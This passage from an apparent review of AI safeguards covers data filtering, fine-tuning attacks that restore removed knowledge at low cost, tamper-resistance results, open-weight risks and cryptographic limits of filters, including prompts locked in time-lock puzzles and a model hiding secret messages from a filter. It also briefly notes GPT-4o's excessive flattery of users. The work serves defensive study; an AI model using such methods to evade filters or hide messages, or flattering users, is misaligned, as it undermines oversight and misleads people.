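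Fine-tuning, which continues training on new text, is a harder test. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, typically failed within a few hundred steps. Models trained on filtered data still resisted after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. Another method, circuit breaking, scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it, but didn't restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

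In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. On medical text, the largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, and the filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions.

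### Where missing knowledge is not enough

An attacker can use the prompt to supply facts that were filtered out of a model's training data. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. The attack adds little if the attacker could have read the abstract instead. It matters more if the model can combine many documents into something the attacker couldn't have worked out.

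Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another group had trained on data without toxic text didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a precise scientific fact comes from a small set of documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without any special knowledge. Nudity in pictures is probably closer to a tendency, since the image model that Friedrich and colleagues trained without unsafe pictures still produced some nudity.

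Restoring the knowledge takes little computing in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be good training text, because the dataset and questions they used cost over $200,000 to make. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing needed to reverse this safeguard would cost under $100 for someone who already has the text.

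Researchers also tested data filtering on protein sequence models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting those proteins but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. This gap grew with model size. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, and for some other families the filter made almost no difference to predictions of how mutations act. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one graphics card and cost $47 to $79. The expense of producing training data offers no protection here, because the sequences come from a public database.

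These studies still show that the weights make a difference. An attacker who controls only the sampler can't easily recover what the filter removed, although changing the weights as well can restore it, often with little effort.

### Raising the price of tampering

Researchers on tamper resistance try to increase the effort such an attack takes. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the documents with the most medical content from the training data, up to 20% of the tokens, and set aside a quarter of what they removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the reserved documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

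They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring each model to the unfiltered model's level on such text.

| Defence | Tokens needed, model with 113 million weights | Tokens needed, model with 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Unlearning after training | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering and suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

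Suppression raised the effort an attacker needed about 20-fold for the larger model and 3-fold for the smaller one, which is encouraging if the trend continues with model size. Performance in other subjects fell modestly, more in biology than in general knowledge. Yet the larger model had trained on roughly 20 billion tokens, and the attacker needed only about 0.01% as many to undo the defence by this measure.

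The row for token filtering also shows why Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000 doesn't measure tamper resistance. A model learns medicine very inefficiently from filtered text, but not from medical papers. The figures in the table also aren't comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, and that may improve before the model can answer questions.

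Work on image models has made similar progress against prompt attacks. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the target that an erasure method trains towards, which cut the success of one prompt attack from 65% to 6%. Such a gain is real for a fixed admissible set and budget, but it doesn't cover attackers who change the noise or the schedule, or who train the model further.

### Weights that anyone can download

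Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can enforce a sampler. The attacker can choose every input and also change the weights, so a guarantee has to survive both. For a budget b, the relevant set is

R_open(b) = { y : the attacker can find altered weights and inputs that produce y, at a total cost of at most b }

The published weights affect this set only through the resources needed to alter them. If b is large enough to train a comparable model from scratch, the weights no longer matter. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) likewise say that an attacker can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can only hope to make this burdensome.

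How much a safeguard that costs $100,000 to remove protects against misuse depends on what other models are available. It protects little if another free model has the same ability and no safeguard, and much more if no other model has the ability. Attackers also benefit from each other's work, since one person can pay for the fine-tuning and share the result. Casper and colleagues report that people have already adapted thousands of open language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

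Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, it restored the earlier version. It couldn't have done so with gpt-oss-120b, an open model downloaded more than 3 million times a month. A safeguard for open weights therefore has to withstand attacks that researchers will invent years after the release, on cheaper hardware.

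Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages. A developer would first offer limited access, watch how people use the model and adjust the safeguards before publishing the weights. This can reveal misuse through prompts, but not what people will do with fine-tuning unless the developer also offers or simulates it.

### Weights that stay with the provider

A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers decides which inputs users control. It can also watch for misuse, close accounts and replace a faulty model. Any safety it can assure is therefore a property of the weights, the sampler and the serving code together. European law also has rules that apply to the whole system. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), by Ball, Gluch and colleagues, notes that Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires risk management for high-risk AI systems.

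Exposing fewer settings is the simplest measure. By the inclusion rule, removing temperature or guidance strength from the interface can't add any harmful output to the reachable set. But it may remove few, because the attacker still controls the prompt, which offers far more choices than all the numerical settings combined. It also makes the provider's product less useful to customers who have good uses for the settings.

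For images, the provider can draw the noise itself and keep the seed secret, so users can only sample repeatedly. At 0.5%, the best rate that noise-targeted training achieved, a user limited to five pictures a day would wait 40 days on average for one that shows nudity. A thousand such users would together receive about 25 a day. The limit therefore works much better at restraining individuals than at keeping the service free of harmful pictures, and someone with many accounts can get around it.

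The provider then has to make sure that the code it tested is the code that runs. A checksum of the model file isn't enough, because the tampered random number generator described earlier left the weights untouched. The check has to cover the sampler, the source of randomness and any filter as well. It also has to continue while the program runs, since malicious code can replace a function in memory without altering the installed files. These checks only guard against changes, so they don't help if the system was already unsafe.

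### What filters can and cannot stop

If an output filter blocks every picture that a detector flags, and nobody can bypass the filter, no prompt or noise will get a flagged picture to the user, even when the network is surjective. This is a stronger guarantee than any erasure method offers. But the guarantee covers only pictures the detector flags, and the attacker can look for harmful ones that it misses.

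Ball and colleagues proved that filters also have theoretical limits, under standard assumptions from cryptography. Their main theorem concerns prompt filters that run much faster than the model. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. To solve one, a computer has to calculate

r^(2^t) mod n

by squaring r, t times in a row, where "mod n" means keeping the remainder after division by n. The maker chose n as the product of two secret primes, p and q, and can use them to take a shortcut. With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker divides 2^10, or 1,024, by (p − 1)(q − 1), or 60, and is left with 4. Raising 2 to the power of 4 then gives 16 at once. With very large numbers, the gap in effort can be as wide as the maker wants.

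In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and disguises it as an innocent prompt. The filter, unlike the model, doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. The theorem shows that this works for some model, which Ball and colleagues construct for the purpose. They acknowledge that the model's behaviour is contrived, but say that cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses turn into real ones, such as the flaw that let a thief steal more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016.

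This theorem doesn't apply if the provider gives the filter as much computing time as the model, which might only double the total computation. Ball and colleagues have further theorems against slower filters, but these assume coordination between the model and the attacker, for instance through a shared secret key. That is a reasonable worry if the model comes from an untrusted supplier, but less pressing if the provider trained the model itself and controls who can change it.

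Their theorem on output filters holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. They show that for any model, there is a second model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's ordinary ones. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. A person can usually recognise nudity at a glance, so the theorem has little bearing on it. The theorem is more relevant to a computer program or business plan whose harm appears only when someone carries it out.

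In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard of harm in this proof depends on the model. The model hides a secret message in its output, and the standard classifies the output as harmful by decoding that message. The filter fails because it has no access to this private channel. Their own framework has a basic requirement that a model behave harmlessly towards an honest user, and a model that hides such messages in its replies to innocent prompts would violate it.

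Villa and colleagues also prove a theorem about combining a component that produces useful answers with a filter that rejects harmful ones. If each does its job securely against a given kind of attacker, the combination is both useful and harmless against that attacker. This justifies building and testing the parts separately. It doesn't make the filter easier to build, because the theorem assumes the filter already withstands attack. Villa and colleagues accept that such a filter may need to be about as complex as the model.

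Dutt and colleagues tested filters on language models that answered hostile prompts. Allowing the filters more queries reduced the rate of harmful answers, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model and filter. The evidence is weak because they identified harmful answers by keywords, which can flag a harmless warning and miss a harmful story.

Some of this floor may also come from the design, because one of the filters always returns the least risky of several answers. Suppose 5% of prompts produce only harmful answers and the rest produce them half the time. With one answer per prompt, 52.5% are harmful. Picking the least risky of ten lowers this to about 5.1%, but generating more answers can't lower it below 5%. A filter that may return nothing doesn't have this floor, though it will also reject some harmless answers.

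Jiang and Haghtalab show that every network of a certain design has inputs that lead to harm, and Ball and colleagues show that some models defeat every efficient filter. Neither result shows that a particular model behind a particular filter must fail. The two defences can make up for each other's weaknesses. If a model draws nudity in 10% of pictures and the filter misses 2% of those, one picture in 500 contains nudity and gets through. If the weights are changed so that the model draws nudity in only 0.5% of pictures, one in 10,000 does. But an attacker will look for prompts on which both defences fail together, so multiplying the two rates overstates the protection against a determined person.
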